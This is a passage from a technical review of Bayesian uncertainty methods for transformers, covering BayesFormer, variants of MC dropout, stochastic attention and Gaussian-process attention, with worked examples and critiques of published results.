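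The model in the paper's equations uses one set of matrices for the whole sequence, so all positions must share the same masks. Giving each position its own copy of each matrix would again justify separate masks, but the inference would then be for a different model.

### What Theorem 1 establishes

The paper's only theorem has two parts. The first is that drawing matrices from $q$ and computing the transformer's output with them is equivalent to one forward pass through BayesFormer. This restates the fact that masking an input is the same as zeroing the corresponding row of the next matrix. The equivalence holds if the masks are shared across tokens and the Gaussian noise in $q$ is negligible.

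The second condition also needs checking, because the paper describes the noise level $\sigma$ as the value used to initialise the weights. If $\sigma$ were 0.02, a draw from $q$ would add noise with that standard deviation to every weight, including the dropped ones, whereas a BayesFormer pass adds none. The original derivation avoided this mismatch by making $\sigma$ tiny.

The second part is that the average of $T$ random passes approximates the posterior prediction. Averaging over a finite number of passes causes an error that shrinks as $T$ grows. Replacing the true posterior with $q$ causes another error, which more passes do not change and the theorem does not bound. The theorem also relies on the rest of the original argument, including the entropy approximation and the divergence that becomes undefined as $\sigma$ goes to zero.

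According to the theorem, one can also approximate predictive uncertainty with confidence intervals from the passes, for example by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the passes with replacement). However, bootstrapping the average gives an interval that narrows towards zero as $T$ grows, because it measures only how precisely the passes estimate the average. MC dropout's uncertainty estimate is the spread of the individual passes, which doesn't shrink in this way.

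*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, credits BayesFormer with simulating samples from a variational posterior. That is a fair description of the first part of the theorem when the masks are shared, but it does not establish how close the variational posterior is to the true one. The review also calls BayesFormer's "attention weights" random variables with independent masks, which is easy to misread because BayesFormer masks the inputs to trained matrices, and the attention weights vary only as a result.

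Before the theorem, Sankararaman and colleagues remark that the optimal solution for their $q$ is "equivalent to the standard transformer training objective". Gal and Ghahramani had made a similar remark about recurrent networks. The two transformer objectives do have the same form, a prediction loss plus weight decay, but they average the loss over different masks, because BayesFormer puts its masks in different places from the standard transformer.

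A one-token input shows the difference. Let the token vector be $(1, 1)$ and the value matrix have a single output with both entries equal to 1, so the output without dropout is 2. Suppose the target is also 2 and surviving numbers are divided by the keep probability, $p = 0.9$. Attention-weight dropout keeps or drops the whole output, so the expected squared error is 0.44. BayesFormer's value mask drops the two entries independently, giving an expected squared error of 0.22. The two methods therefore penalise the same trained weights differently. If their objectives were the same, there would also be little reason to expect BayesFormer to perform better.

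The weight decay doesn't come from the derivation either. With a standard normal prior, the amount of data and the keep probability would determine the weight decay, but Sankararaman and colleagues pretrained BayesFormer with the baseline's hyperparameters.

### The 2022 experiments

In the largest experiment, Sankararaman and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa-base, a language model of the BERT family, and a BayesFormer version of it for 250,000 steps on the same 16 GB of Wikipedia and book text, with $p = 0.9$ for the new masks. They then fine-tuned both on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE collection. Two smaller experiments covered the Long Range Arena, a set of five tasks with long inputs, and German–English translation with about 160,000 training examples. Both used $p = 0.95$ for the new masks.

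| Test | Standard transformer | BayesFormer |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE, average score | 84.6 | 85.0 |
| Long Range Arena, average accuracy (%) | 57.5 | 58.9 |
| Translation, test BLEU | 34.5 | 34.8 |

The GLUE and Long Range Arena scores are medians of five runs. BayesFormer improved on six of the eight GLUE tasks and did slightly worse on sentiment classification. The gains were larger with pretraining on Wikipedia alone. The score on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatically acceptable, rose from 21.3 to 32.1, and the score on a small inference task rose from 59.2 to 65. This fits the paper's explanation that BayesFormer reduces overfitting.

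These tests measure the quality of predictions and provide little evidence about uncertainty. The closest evidence is a plot of the loss on one paraphrase task, where RoBERTa-base began to overfit in the third epoch of fine-tuning while BayesFormer's negative log-likelihood kept falling. Negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes, but any effective regulariser might improve it.

The results also don't isolate the effect of where the masks are placed. In translation, BayesFormer kept the baseline's dropout probabilities wherever the two models shared a dropout site and added new masks elsewhere, so it had more sources of noise as well as different ones. The paper also reports gains for BayesFormer with each of five approximations to attention that take less compute, though most gains were small compared with the variation between runs. Those models had new masks before and after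 the attention unit but unchanged dropout inside it, so they don't test the full Bayesian design.

Only the active-learning experiment used the variation between passes. Sankararaman and colleagues first fine-tuned on a random 10% of CoLA, then scored the remaining sentences and added the highest-scoring ones in a single round. The score, called BALD, is

$$H\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \pi_t\Big) - \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T H(\pi_t),$$

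where $\pi_t$ is the vector of class probabilities from pass $t$ and $H$ is the entropy. It is high when individual passes are confident but disagree. Two passes that give a sentence probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being acceptable have a score of 0.37, while two passes that both give 0.5 have a score of zero.

With 11 passes per sentence and few additional labels, BayesFormer scored more than four points higher than either RoBERTa-base with the same selection method or random selection. The gap closed with more labels. This is the best evidence in the paper that BayesFormer's uncertainty is useful. However, the models also differed in how well they learned from the same sentences, and the paper doesn't say which model was trained on the random selection. A cleaner test would train the same model on each set of selected sentences.

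BayesFormer also scored higher on CoLA with some labels left out (62.8) than with all of them (59.6). But in the GLUE experiment it scored 63.3 after fine-tuning on the full data set, so the improvement may just reflect variation between runs.

BayesFormer reports no calibration error for any of its experiments and doesn't test whether the spread increases for unfamiliar inputs. Its results therefore don't settle the doubts raised by *Pathologies in priors and inference for Bayesian transformers* (2021), which found that weight-space inference did not improve on ordinary training.

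### Learning which weights to drop

BayesFormer uses the data to train its matrices but draws its masks with a fixed probability. *Likelihood-guided Regularization in Attention Based Models* tries to infer the masks as well. Salem and Kim (2025) give every individual weight its own binary variable, as in DropConnect, and choose its probability from two considerations. Read as a probability of dropping the weight, their rule is

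$$\Pr(\text{drop}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(2\bar r + \Delta + \log\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the training log-likelihood when the weight is dropped, $\delta$ is a baseline drop probability, and $\bar r$ is the average drop probability of the connections that carry the signal onward, with larger connections counting for more. The $\bar r$ term makes neighbouring variables tend to agree, as in the Ising model of magnetism, so Salem and Kim call the method Ising regularisation.

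With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\bar r = 0.1$, a weight that doesn't affect the likelihood has a 12% chance of being dropped. If dropping it would lower the log-likelihood by 5, the chance falls to about 0.1%. In principle, this dependence on the likelihood answers Le Folgoc and colleagues' objection that MC dropout never uses the data to update its masks.

The implementation is less convincing. Calculating $\Delta$ exactly would require too many forward passes, so Salem and Kim replace it with the curvature of the objective with respect to the weight. A second-order expansion around an optimum approximates $\Delta$ as half the squared weight times the curvature. Their formula leaves out the squared weight, so a negligible weight and a large one can get the same score.

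The paper is also inconsistent about what its binary variables mean. In the equation for the weights, a value of 1 means that the weight is dropped, but the training procedure starts by setting every variable to 1 and fitting the network, which makes sense only if 1 means that the weight is kept. If 1 means dropped, the rule makes important weights more likely to be dropped, because the approximate curvature is never negative.

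Salem and Kim state that their method reduces to BayesFormer when all the variables have the same probability. But equal probabilities give DropConnect, which masks each weight independently, whereas BayesFormer drops all the weights in a row together. For a row of 64 weights and a keep probability of $p = 0.9$, BayesFormer erases the whole row a tenth of the time, while independent masks do so with probability $10^{-64}$.

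They compared the method with fixed dropout and DropConnect in vision transformers, training on ten random samples of each size. With the largest training sets in their results, the average accuracies were:

| Data set and baseline keep probability | DropConnect | Dropout | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 66.1% | 59.1% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 47.9% | 55.2% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.9 | 57.4% | 76.9% | 64.2% |
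| CIFAR-100, 0.5 | 19.6% | 30.0% | 47.8% |

Learned masks helped most when the baseline removed half the weights, presumably because the masks could restore the useful ones. At a keep probability of 0.9, a fixed method was better on both data sets. The CIFAR-100 figures need some caution because dropout, oddly, scored 76.9% with 100 classes and only 59.1% with ten, supposedly from the same number of training images.

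Unlike most of the BayesFormer tests, this study looked at calibration, though only in plots. Salem and Kim found that learned masks were underconfident on the simpler data sets but best calibrated on the harder ones when training data were scarce. They also count the symmetrical, bell-shaped distribution of the predictions' entropy in the method's favour, but that shape isn't evidence of calibration because it doesn't show how often the predictions are right.

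### Replacing the masks with a penalty

One can also try to keep dropout's effect on training while removing its randomness. Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026), in *Explicit Dropout*, add separate penalties for the query, key, value and feed-forward computations. The query penalty is half the expected squared change in the unscaled logits when a mask removes entries from the query inputs:

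$$J_Q = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\|\tilde X W_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top}\|^2,$$

where $\tilde X$ contains the removed entries and zeros elsewhere.

To evaluate this, one needs the average of $\tilde X^{\top}\tilde X$ over masks. Two different entries of a token vector are both removed with probability $(1-p)^2$, but the probability that an entry is removed "together with itself" is just $1-p$. The correct average is therefore

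$$\mathbb E[\tilde X^{\top}\tilde X] = (1-p)^2X^{\top}X + p(1-p)\,\mathrm{diag}(X^{\top}X),$$

where the last term keeps only the diagonal of $X^{\top}X$. Agrawal and colleagues treat an entry's mask as independent of itself and get only the first term. At the keep probability of 0.8 in their experiments, this makes the diagonal five times too small.

The missing term is the variance of the dropout noise. The term they keep arises because dropping entries without rescaling the rest lowers the average input. Dividing the surviving entries by $p$, as in the inverted dropout they say they are modelling, removes that term and leaves only a variance term.

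Their query penalty then simplifies to

$$J_Q = \tfrac12(1-p)^2\,\|XW_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top}\|^2,$$

which just penalises large logits. The key penalty simplifies to exactly the same expression, so the two can't regularise the network differently at the same strength. The results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83.9% with the query penalty and 84.1% with the key penalty, well within the variation between runs.

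The value penalty did better, with 86.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 85.5% for DropKey and 85.2% for DropAttention. On CIFAR-100, however, DropKey reached 59.1%, while the best version of the new method reached 56.8%. Differences on video and music tasks were mostly small. Agrawal and colleagues averaged five runs in each case and measured only accuracy or, for video, average precision.

A deterministic penalty is compatible with the Bayesian reading if it equals the exact difference between the expected dropout loss and the loss without dropout. Training then optimises the same ELBO with less noise, and one can still draw masks from $q$ at prediction time. Srivastava and colleagues derived such a penalty for linear regression, and it consists entirely of the variance that is missing here. In a transformer, the softmax and later layers make the expected loss much harder to calculate,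 and Agrawal and colleagues found no straightforward formula for masking several inputs to attention at once, as BayesFormer does. Their method therefore trains a single set of weights with a useful penalty on large activations, and no variational argument justifies turning dropout on afterwards to measure its uncertainty.

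## Can attention logits or weights have a posterior of their own?

Attention logits and weights can have a posterior of their own if the model treats them as local latent variables, which are unobserved quantities sampled anew for each input. The trained matrices then stay fixed and the attention step itself is random, whereas BayesFormer made attention random by making the matrices random. Ordinary attention dropout has an exact variational interpretation of this kind, in which the dropout mask is the latent variable. Several later methods replace the fixed mask distribution with one that the network learns. Most of them describe uncertainty about where to attend in a particular input, not uncertainty about the network's parameters.

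### The mask as a local latent variable

Write $\theta$ for all the network's trained parameters. For each input $x$, the model draws a mask $z$ from a fixed prior $p(z)$, which keeps each entry with probability $p$, and then draws the output from $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$. Summing over masks gives the probability of the output, and Bayes' theorem gives the posterior of the mask:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z)\,p_\theta(y \mid x, z), \qquad p_\theta(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p(z)\,p_\theta(y \mid x, z)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

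If we take the log of the second equation and average it over the prior, we get

$$\mathbb E_{p(z)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x, y)\big).$$

Attention dropout maximises the left-hand side, because the log-likelihood under one random mask is an unbiased estimate of it. The left-hand side is also the ELBO when $q$ equals the prior, because the KL term from $q$ to the prior is then zero.

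This identity is exact. Both distributions cover the same finite set of masks, so we don't need narrow Gaussians, and the divergence is finite as long as every mask gives the observed output some probability. The identity holds for both attention-weight dropout and logit dropout, provided there is a rule for the mask that drops every key. It also avoids the problem with identical tokens, because each mask entry belongs to a pair of positions, so the model itself allows two copies of a token to receive different attention.

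Suppose a single mask entry keeps its key with probability $p = 0.9$, and the observed output has probability 0.8 if the mask keeps the key and 0.2 if it drops it. The marginal probability of the output is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$, and its log is $-0.301$. The dropout objective is $0.9\log 0.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 = -0.362$, which is lower by 0.061. After seeing the output, the probability that the mask kept the key is $0.72/0.74 = 0.973$, and the KL divergence from the prior $(0.9, 0.1)$ to the posterior $(0.973, 0.027)$ is also 0.061.

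In attention dropout, $q$ is fixed, so training can lower the divergence only by changing the network, which moves the posterior. Ordinary variational inference holds the posterior fixed and fits $q$ to it. If training raises the likelihood under the dropped mask from 0.2 to 0.5, the posterior moves closer to the prior and the divergence falls to 0.009. This is the familiar pressure on the network to work without any particular key. But training maximises the whole objective, so the divergence can also rise. If training instead raises the likelihood under the kept mask from 0.8 to 0.95, the objective improves to $-0.207$ even though the divergence increases to 0.074.

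Weight decay still acts on $\theta$, but training finds only a single value of $\theta$, not a distribution. We can get closer to the log marginal by averaging the probabilities from several masks before taking the log. Using two masks per data point raises the expected objective in the example from $-0.362$ to $-0.322$.

### What the average and the spread mean

For a new input, we haven't observed an output yet, so there is nothing with which to update its mask. The correct prediction for this model is therefore the average over the prior:

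$$p_\theta(y^* \mid x^*) = \sum_z p(z)\,p_\theta(y^* \mid x^*, z).$$

MC dropout estimates exactly this average. Le Folgoc and colleagues object that MC dropout samples its masks from the prior. Their objection applies when all the data share one unknown mask, but not when each input has its own. In the example, the correct probability is 0.74, while a pass that keeps the key gives 0.8.

The probability in the example has a standard deviation of 0.18 across masks, but the calculation involves no uncertainty about $\theta$. If a million more training examples left the best $\theta$ unchanged, the standard deviation would still be 0.18. A different network that gave 0.74 under every mask would make the same prediction with no spread. The difference between the two networks matters only when one mask affects several outputs. If two outputs each have probability 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the same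 mask entry, the probability of both is 0.58, compared with 0.55 for independent outputs.

The size of the data set also matters in a different way. When all the data share the same parameters, the ELBO has a single KL term, so a flexible $q$ can become narrower as data accumulate. With a local variable $z_n$ for each example, the lower bound is

$$\sum_{n=1}^N \Big\{\mathbb E_q[\log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n, z_n)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_n)\,\|\,p(z_n)\big)\Big\}.$$

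Every example adds its own KL term, so the balance is the same with ten examples as with a million.

### Learned distributions over attention

The lower bound for local variables remains valid if $q$ and the prior depend on the input, because both then belong to a model of $y$ given $x$. This removes the objection that attention weights have no fixed prior, and researchers have used this freedom in several ways. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) added Gaussian noise to attention logits in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) put distributions on the exponentials of the logits, before the softmax divides them by their total, in *Bayesian Attention Modules*. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2021) extended this to a hierarchy of layers in *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks*. In *Pathologies in priors and inference for Bayesian transformers*,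 Cinquin, Horn, Immer and Fortuin gave the attention weights a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that sum to one. Pei, Wang and Szarvas (2021) sampled attention without a prior in *Transformer Uncertainty Estimation with Hierarchical Stochastic Attention*. Chen and Li (2023) moved the distribution to the outputs of attention in *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes*.

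| Method | Random quantity | Prior | $q$ | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention dropout | Mask | Bernoulli with fixed $p$ | Same as the prior | Zero |
| Heo and colleagues | Logits, and the parameters that produce them | Gaussian for both; the network computes the logits' mean and variance | Same as the prior for logits; dropout for parameters | Zero for logits; weight decay for parameters |
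| Fan and colleagues | Unnormalised attention weights | Gamma or lognormal, from the keys | Weibull or lognormal, from queries and keys | Exact formula for each layer, given earlier layers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unnormalised attention weights in successive layers | Gamma, from the keys | Weibull, with input-dependent scale and shape | Same formula as for the Weibull above |
| Cinquin and colleagues | Attention weights | Built from gamma variables proportional to the computed weights | Dirichlet centred on the computed weights | Exact formula for gamma distributions |
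| Pei and colleagues | Attention over values and over learned centroids | None | Softmax with random noise | None from a prior |
| Chen and Li | Attention outputs | Gaussian process | Gaussian at chosen reference points | Between Gaussians |

### Noise without a penalty

Heo and colleagues used a recurrent network for medical records, with attention over time steps and over measurements. For each attention logit, the network computes the mean and variance of a Gaussian and samples the logit from it during training. Because they set $q$ for the logits equal to the prior, the objective is the average log-likelihood under the noise plus weight decay for the parameters.

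The objective therefore doesn't directly reward the network for keeping the noise. For a given input and fixed later layers, the objective's average over attention patterns can't be higher than its value at the best pattern. If half the draws give the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.6, always producing the first kind would improve the objective. This holds even when the output is inherently unpredictable, since the output layer can express that uncertainty by itself. Noise can still help if the network can't compute the best pattern, and it may reduce overfitting during training, but its size isn't the width of a posterior that balances evidence against a prior.

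The method improved calibration. For predicting deaths in intensive care from 4,000 patient records, the calibration error was 7.2% with deterministic attention, 5.0% with noise of the same variance for every input, and 4.2% with input-dependent noise. For predicting sepsis, the errors were 3.1%, 2.0% and 1.8%. Accuracy at ranking patients by risk of death rose from 0.765 to 0.783 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the intervals around these scores, about 0.02 on each side, overlap.

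Heo and colleagues also let the network decline to predict when its answers varied too much across 30 passes. For the same share of correct predictions, it made fewer wrong ones than a network with deterministic attention and MC dropout. The passes used both random attention and MC dropout, so the result supports using the two together to flag unreliable predictions.

The more recent *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) makes a stronger claim about what logit noise means. It adds Gaussian noise with a learned scale to the logits to "encode epistemic uncertainty" about which past times matter. It reports that adding this noise to a model that already had MC dropout and variational layers reduced the forecast error by 4.8%. The error score assesses the whole forecast distribution, so it can't show which kind of uncertainty improved. *Neuronal Stochastic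 Attention Circuit (NSAC) for Probabilistic Representation Learning* (2026) makes the logits follow a random process in continuous time. Their distribution is Gaussian and can be written down without simulating the process.

Pei and colleagues used a different kind of noise. They add random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logits, divide by a temperature and apply the softmax. As the temperature approaches zero, each draw selects a single key, with the same probability as its ordinary attention weight at temperature 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 would select the three keys in 67%, 24% and 9% of the draws. Higher temperatures spread each draw over more keys. (Their equation takes the log of the raw query–key score, which is undefined when the score is negative. The method works as intended if one uses the exponential of the score instead.)

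Applying this noise directly to attention made the network's uncertainty more useful on unfamiliar text but reduced its accuracy on familiar text. Pei and colleagues therefore added an earlier step that replaces each key with a random mixture of learned vectors called centroids. They reported that the full method matched MC dropout and ensembles on unfamiliar text while mostly improving accuracy on familiar text. Their description starts from the usual ELBO over network weights, but the attention method has no prior over attention and so no posterior to approximate. The method does include a KL divergence, but it measures how closely the random attention weights match the deterministic ones.

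### Priors computed from the keys

Fan and colleagues have a KL term that does more work. For a logit $g$, their Weibull version draws the unnormalised attention weight as

$$S = e^g\,\frac{(-\log(1-u))^{1/k}}{\Gamma(1 + 1/k)},$$

where $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $k$ is a shape parameter that the user chooses. The average of $S$ is $e^g$, as in ordinary attention. Dividing the draws for each query by their sum gives random attention weights that add up to one.

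The ratio of the standard deviation of $S$ to its mean depends only on $k$:

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{\Gamma(1+2/k)}{\Gamma(1+1/k)^2} - 1}.$$

At $k = 3.3$, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is one third for every key in every input, the same as for a dropout weight at $p = 0.9$. Training can change the mean but not this ratio.

The prior expresses how important each key is before the model considers the query. In image captioning, for example, it can favour the prominent parts of a picture before the model starts writing the caption. A small network computes the shape parameters of the gamma prior from the keys, and a softmax makes them sum to one. When gamma samples from this prior are normalised into attention weights, they strongly favour attention concentrated on a few keys. With 100 equally important keys, the expected sum of the squared attention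 weights is about 0.5, compared with 0.01 if attention were uniform.

The lognormal version shows most clearly what the KL term penalises. If $q$ and the prior have the same $\sigma$, a logit $g$ and a prior score $\psi$ contribute

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{(g - \sigma^2/2 - \psi)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, equal prior scores of one third and $\sigma = 1$, the three terms add up to 1.04. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the attention weights unchanged but raises the total to 156. The lower bound is still valid because the attention weights are a function of $S$, but it is looser than a bound on the weights themselves. The prior therefore regularises the scale of the logits as well as how attention is distributed.

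The true posterior of $S$ depends on both $x$ and $y$. Fan and colleagues leave out the part of $y$ that isn't available at prediction time, so that they can use $q$ on new inputs. As a result, $q$ can only be a compromise between the posteriors for different possible answers. Exact prediction in their model would average over the prior, but that prior ignores the query, so attention drawn from it would differ between queries only by chance. They predict with $q$ instead. Their training objective is also a lower bound on the log-likelihood of that prediction, since an average of logs can't exceed the log of the average. The method is therefore coherent as prediction, but $q$ has become part of the model and the prior acts as a regulariser, much as Melis and colleagues said of dropout.

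An ablation shows how much the KL term contributes. In a network that classifies the nodes of a graph, deterministic attention had accuracies of 83.0%, 72.5% and 77.3% on three data sets. Random attention without any KL term raised these to 83.4%, 72.9% and 78.5%, and the full Weibull method raised them to 83.8%, 73.5% and 78.8%. Randomness alone therefore accounted for between 40% and 80% of each gain. Fan and colleagues also tested random attention on answering questions about images. It barely changed accuracy on the original images (from 66.95% to 67.02%), but raised it from 61.3% to 62.9% when noise was added to the image features. A score for whether the model was uncertain about its mistakes and confident otherwise rose from 70.0 to 71.2 on the original images. For this score, the baseline used dropout to estimate uncertainty, while the new method used dropout and random attention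 together.

Zhang and colleagues let the network compute the shape $k$ as well as the scale, so the relative spread can differ between keys. One part of their formula for $k$ is $e^g$. From that part alone, a logit of 0 gives a relative spread of 1 and a logit of 2 gives 0.16, so the noise is proportionally smaller for keys with higher logits. Adding the same constant to every logit, which has no effect on ordinary attention weights, changes the amount of noise.

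In practice they drew $u$ between 0.1 and 0.9 to avoid numerical problems. This removes both tails, so the draws no longer come from the Weibull distribution in the KL formula. At $k = 1$ and a scale of 1, the change reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.57.

Zhang and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from testing language models on a different kind of text from the one used for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its calibration error on the new text was 7.0% with ordinary attention, 6.4% with Fan and colleagues' method and 5.1% with the new method. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 74.3%. For RoBERTa, the error fell from 3.6% to 2.7% on the new text but rose from 1.9% to 2.6% on the original kind. They also reported a translation score of 34.2 BLEU, against 33.8 for the earlier method and 32.8 for deterministic attention, though such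 gains are harder to interpret on English–German-style translation benchmarks.

### Why weight-space inference failed in small transformers

Cinquin and colleagues turned to attention weights after finding that Bayesian inference over a transformer's parameters didn't help. They used four tasks: MNIST digit classification, part-of-speech tagging, and two artificial time series, M1 and M2. The networks were small, with one or two attention blocks, a single head and vectors of 32 or 64 numbers.

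They tried variational inference with five families of distributions over the parameters, from Gaussian to the heavy-tailed Cauchy. They also tried dropout with learned keep probabilities and the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained parameters using the curvature of the loss. The baselines were an ordinary network and an ensemble of 30.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST log-likelihood | Word-labelling accuracy | Word-labelling log-likelihood | M1 log-likelihood | M2 log-likelihood |
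|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.9% | −0.074 | 97.1% | −3.71 | −26.2 | −26.6 |
| Ensemble of 30 | 98.3% | −0.113 | 97.1% | −4.24 | −26.0 | −28.6 |
| Gaussian variational inference | 10.1% | −3.18 | 87.1% | −17.86 | −27.2 | −35.4 |
| Laplace approximation | 97.2% | −0.088 | 95.9% | −4.54 | −26.3 | −32.9 |
| Learned dropout | 98.1% | −0.064 | 96.4% | −8.20 | −25.8 | −27.1 |
| Gaussian attention logits | 97.9% | −0.072 | 96.9% | −3.97 | −26.2 | −26.4 |
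| Dirichlet attention | 97.4% | −0.105 | 96.8% | −3.97 | −22.0 | −24.8 |

Variational inference over all the parameters did worse than both baselines on every task, and changing the family of distributions made little difference. The Laplace approximation did better but didn't improve on ordinary training. Learned dropout had the best log-likelihood in the table on MNIST and did better than both baselines on M1, but it did badly on word labelling. Restricting variational inference to the first attention layer raised its MNIST accuracy to 95.9%.

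Cinquin and colleagues concluded that the prior was at least partly to blame. They trained 900 transformers in the ordinary way and found that no single family of distributions fitted the resulting parameters on all the tasks. On MNIST and word labelling the parameters looked roughly Gaussian, while on the artificial series they had heavier tails. Priors chosen from these observations improved the likelihood in nearly every case, though by less than 5% outside MNIST. They argued that a simple prior over parameters implies a complicated and poorly understood prior over the functions a transformer computes. When they drew parameters from the standard priors, some of the untrained networks made confident predictions. The improved priors almost always gave predictions close to uniform, which better expresses ignorance.

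The MNIST results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Most of the variational methods improved by 27–33% there, but only from log-likelihoods between $-3.2$ and $-3.5$ to about $-2.3$, the score of a guess that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. The improved priors fixed the predictions before training, but the trained networks still learned almost nothing. The approximate posterior or the optimisation could be at fault, and a failure this complete tells us little about how the exact posterior would perform. Chen and Li later found the same underfitting in transformers when they gave each parameter an independent Gaussian.

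Dirichlet attention avoids the difficulty by leaving the parameters at single trained values. For a query with computed attention weights $a_j$, it draws random attention weights from a Dirichlet distribution with the same means and

$$\text{variance} = \frac{a_j(1-a_j)}{s+1},$$

where $s$ is a sharpness parameter. With attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and $s = 9$, the standard deviations are 0.15, 0.14 and 0.09. In the basic version, variational inference learns the sharpness, and all inputs share it. The prior has the same proportions as $q$, so the KL term is zero when their sharpness is equal, and $q$ has very little freedom to fit any particular input.

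The method's likelihoods were competitive, and on the artificial series they were the best. But on M1 its squared error in predicting the variance was 0.430, against 0.014 for ordinary training. Its log-likelihood there, $-22.0$, is also oddly high. The noise in M1 has variance 0.5, so a model that knew the process exactly should average about $-25.7$ over the 24 steps of a sequence. Chance variation across 80 test sequences could shift this average by a few tenths, but is very unlikely to raise it to $-22.0$. This result is therefore weak evidence for better uncertainty. Letting the sharpness depend on the input improved the likelihood on MNIST and word labelling but worsened it on both artificial series.

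Chen and Li argued that the shared distribution was too restrictive for complex problems and noted that the tests used only shallow networks and simple data. The comparison also doesn't show that a Bayesian transformer works once inference moves to attention, because a network with fixed parameters and a little noise in its attention should perform much like an ordinary one.

*Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) describes a related method that needs no new training. The method treats each row of attention weights as probabilities over tokens, samples tokens from them, and averages the sampled tokens' values instead of taking the usual weighted average. A concentration parameter controls how closely the result follows ordinary attention. The sampling noise is largest when attention is divided between tokens with different values, and it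 disappears when all the attention goes to one token, even if the input is unfamiliar.

### A Gaussian process over attention outputs

Chen and Li started from a resemblance between attention and a sparse Gaussian process. Such a process summarises what it knows through its values $u$ at a limited set of reference points, called inducing points. If $q(u)$ is Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $S$, the mean at the queries is $K_{qk}K_{kk}^{-1}m$, where the matrices $K$ contain covariances between queries and keys, and the keys serve as inducing points. Setting $v = K_{kk}^{-1}m$ turns this into $K_{qk}v$, which is attention with a covariance function in place of the softmax. The process then also supplies a covariance:

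$$\Sigma = K_{qq} + K_{qk}\big(K_{kk}^{-1}SK_{kk}^{-1} - K_{kk}^{-1}\big)K_{kq}.$$

With one key, a prior variance of 1 and $S = 0.1$, the variance is 0.1 for a query at the key. It rises to 0.67 when the covariance between query and key falls to 0.61, and approaches 1 far from the key. MC dropout often lacked this increase in variance with distance.

In self-attention, however, the covariance function must be symmetric, which requires $W_Q = W_K$. Every query then coincides with a key, and the formula reduces to $\Sigma = S$. The variance is therefore whatever the network outputs for a given input, regardless of the distance between a query and the keys. The amount of computation also grows with the cube of the sequence length.

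Chen and Li reduced the computation by adding global inducing points, which all inputs share, and computing the variance from those alone. The variance also depends on distance again, so a token far from all the global points gets a high variance and the method can respond to an input unlike the training data. Each layer passes a random draw of its output to the next, and the lower bound contains a KL term for every head and layer. The projection matrices still have single trained values.

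They tested small transformers on images and text, training each from scratch because the new attention can't use an ordinary pretrained model. The Gaussian-process transformers were better calibrated overall than the other single-model methods, at similar accuracy, but the gap narrowed when the training set was enlarged with altered copies of the images. For detecting unfamiliar images, they ranked eight methods on six tasks by how well the entropy of the predictions separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 4.3 for a Laplace approximation on the last layer, 4.5 for the Gaussian process, 5.7 for MC dropout and 6.2 for ordinary training. An ensemble of ordinary transformers averaged 1.7, and an ensemble of the Gaussian-process transformers averaged 1.3.

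Later work has addressed the requirement that the query and key matrices be equal. *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation* (2025) uses correlated processes for the attention outputs, and *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) describes another variant that combines two processes so that the matrices can differ.

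*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation instead. It treats a sequence's keys as the inputs of a regression, its values as noisy observations and its queries as the points to predict. It approximates the covariance function with a fixed number of sine and cosine functions at random frequencies, so computation grows only linearly with sequence length. The random quantities are the frequencies and the attention outputs. The prior over frequencies is a Gaussian with a learned mean and variance, and $q$ equals that prior, so there is again no KL term.

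On CIFAR-10, this method was 75.9% accurate with a calibration error of 4.6%. MC dropout was 71.3% accurate with a calibration error of 6.4%, and Chen and Li's method had 66.5% and 2.5%. On the most severely corrupted images, the new method's calibration error was 16.0%, compared with 20.9% for ordinary training.

Mahfoozi and colleagues also added noise to 12 of the 256 patches of an image and found that the variance rose around those patches, while the predicted class stayed the same. The regression formula explains why. In their basic version queries and keys are equal, so if a token appears $n$ times and is unrelated to all the others, its variance is

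$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n + \sigma^2},$$

for a prior variance of 1 and observation noise $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a unique token has variance 0.5 and a token with nine copies has 0.1. The variance therefore measures how unusual a token is within its own input. A noisy patch stands out from the rest of a picture, but a picture made entirely of one unfamiliar texture could have a low variance throughout. They call the result "a fully Bayesian model", but all the projection matrices are point estimates.

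### Unsure about the parameters or unsure about the input

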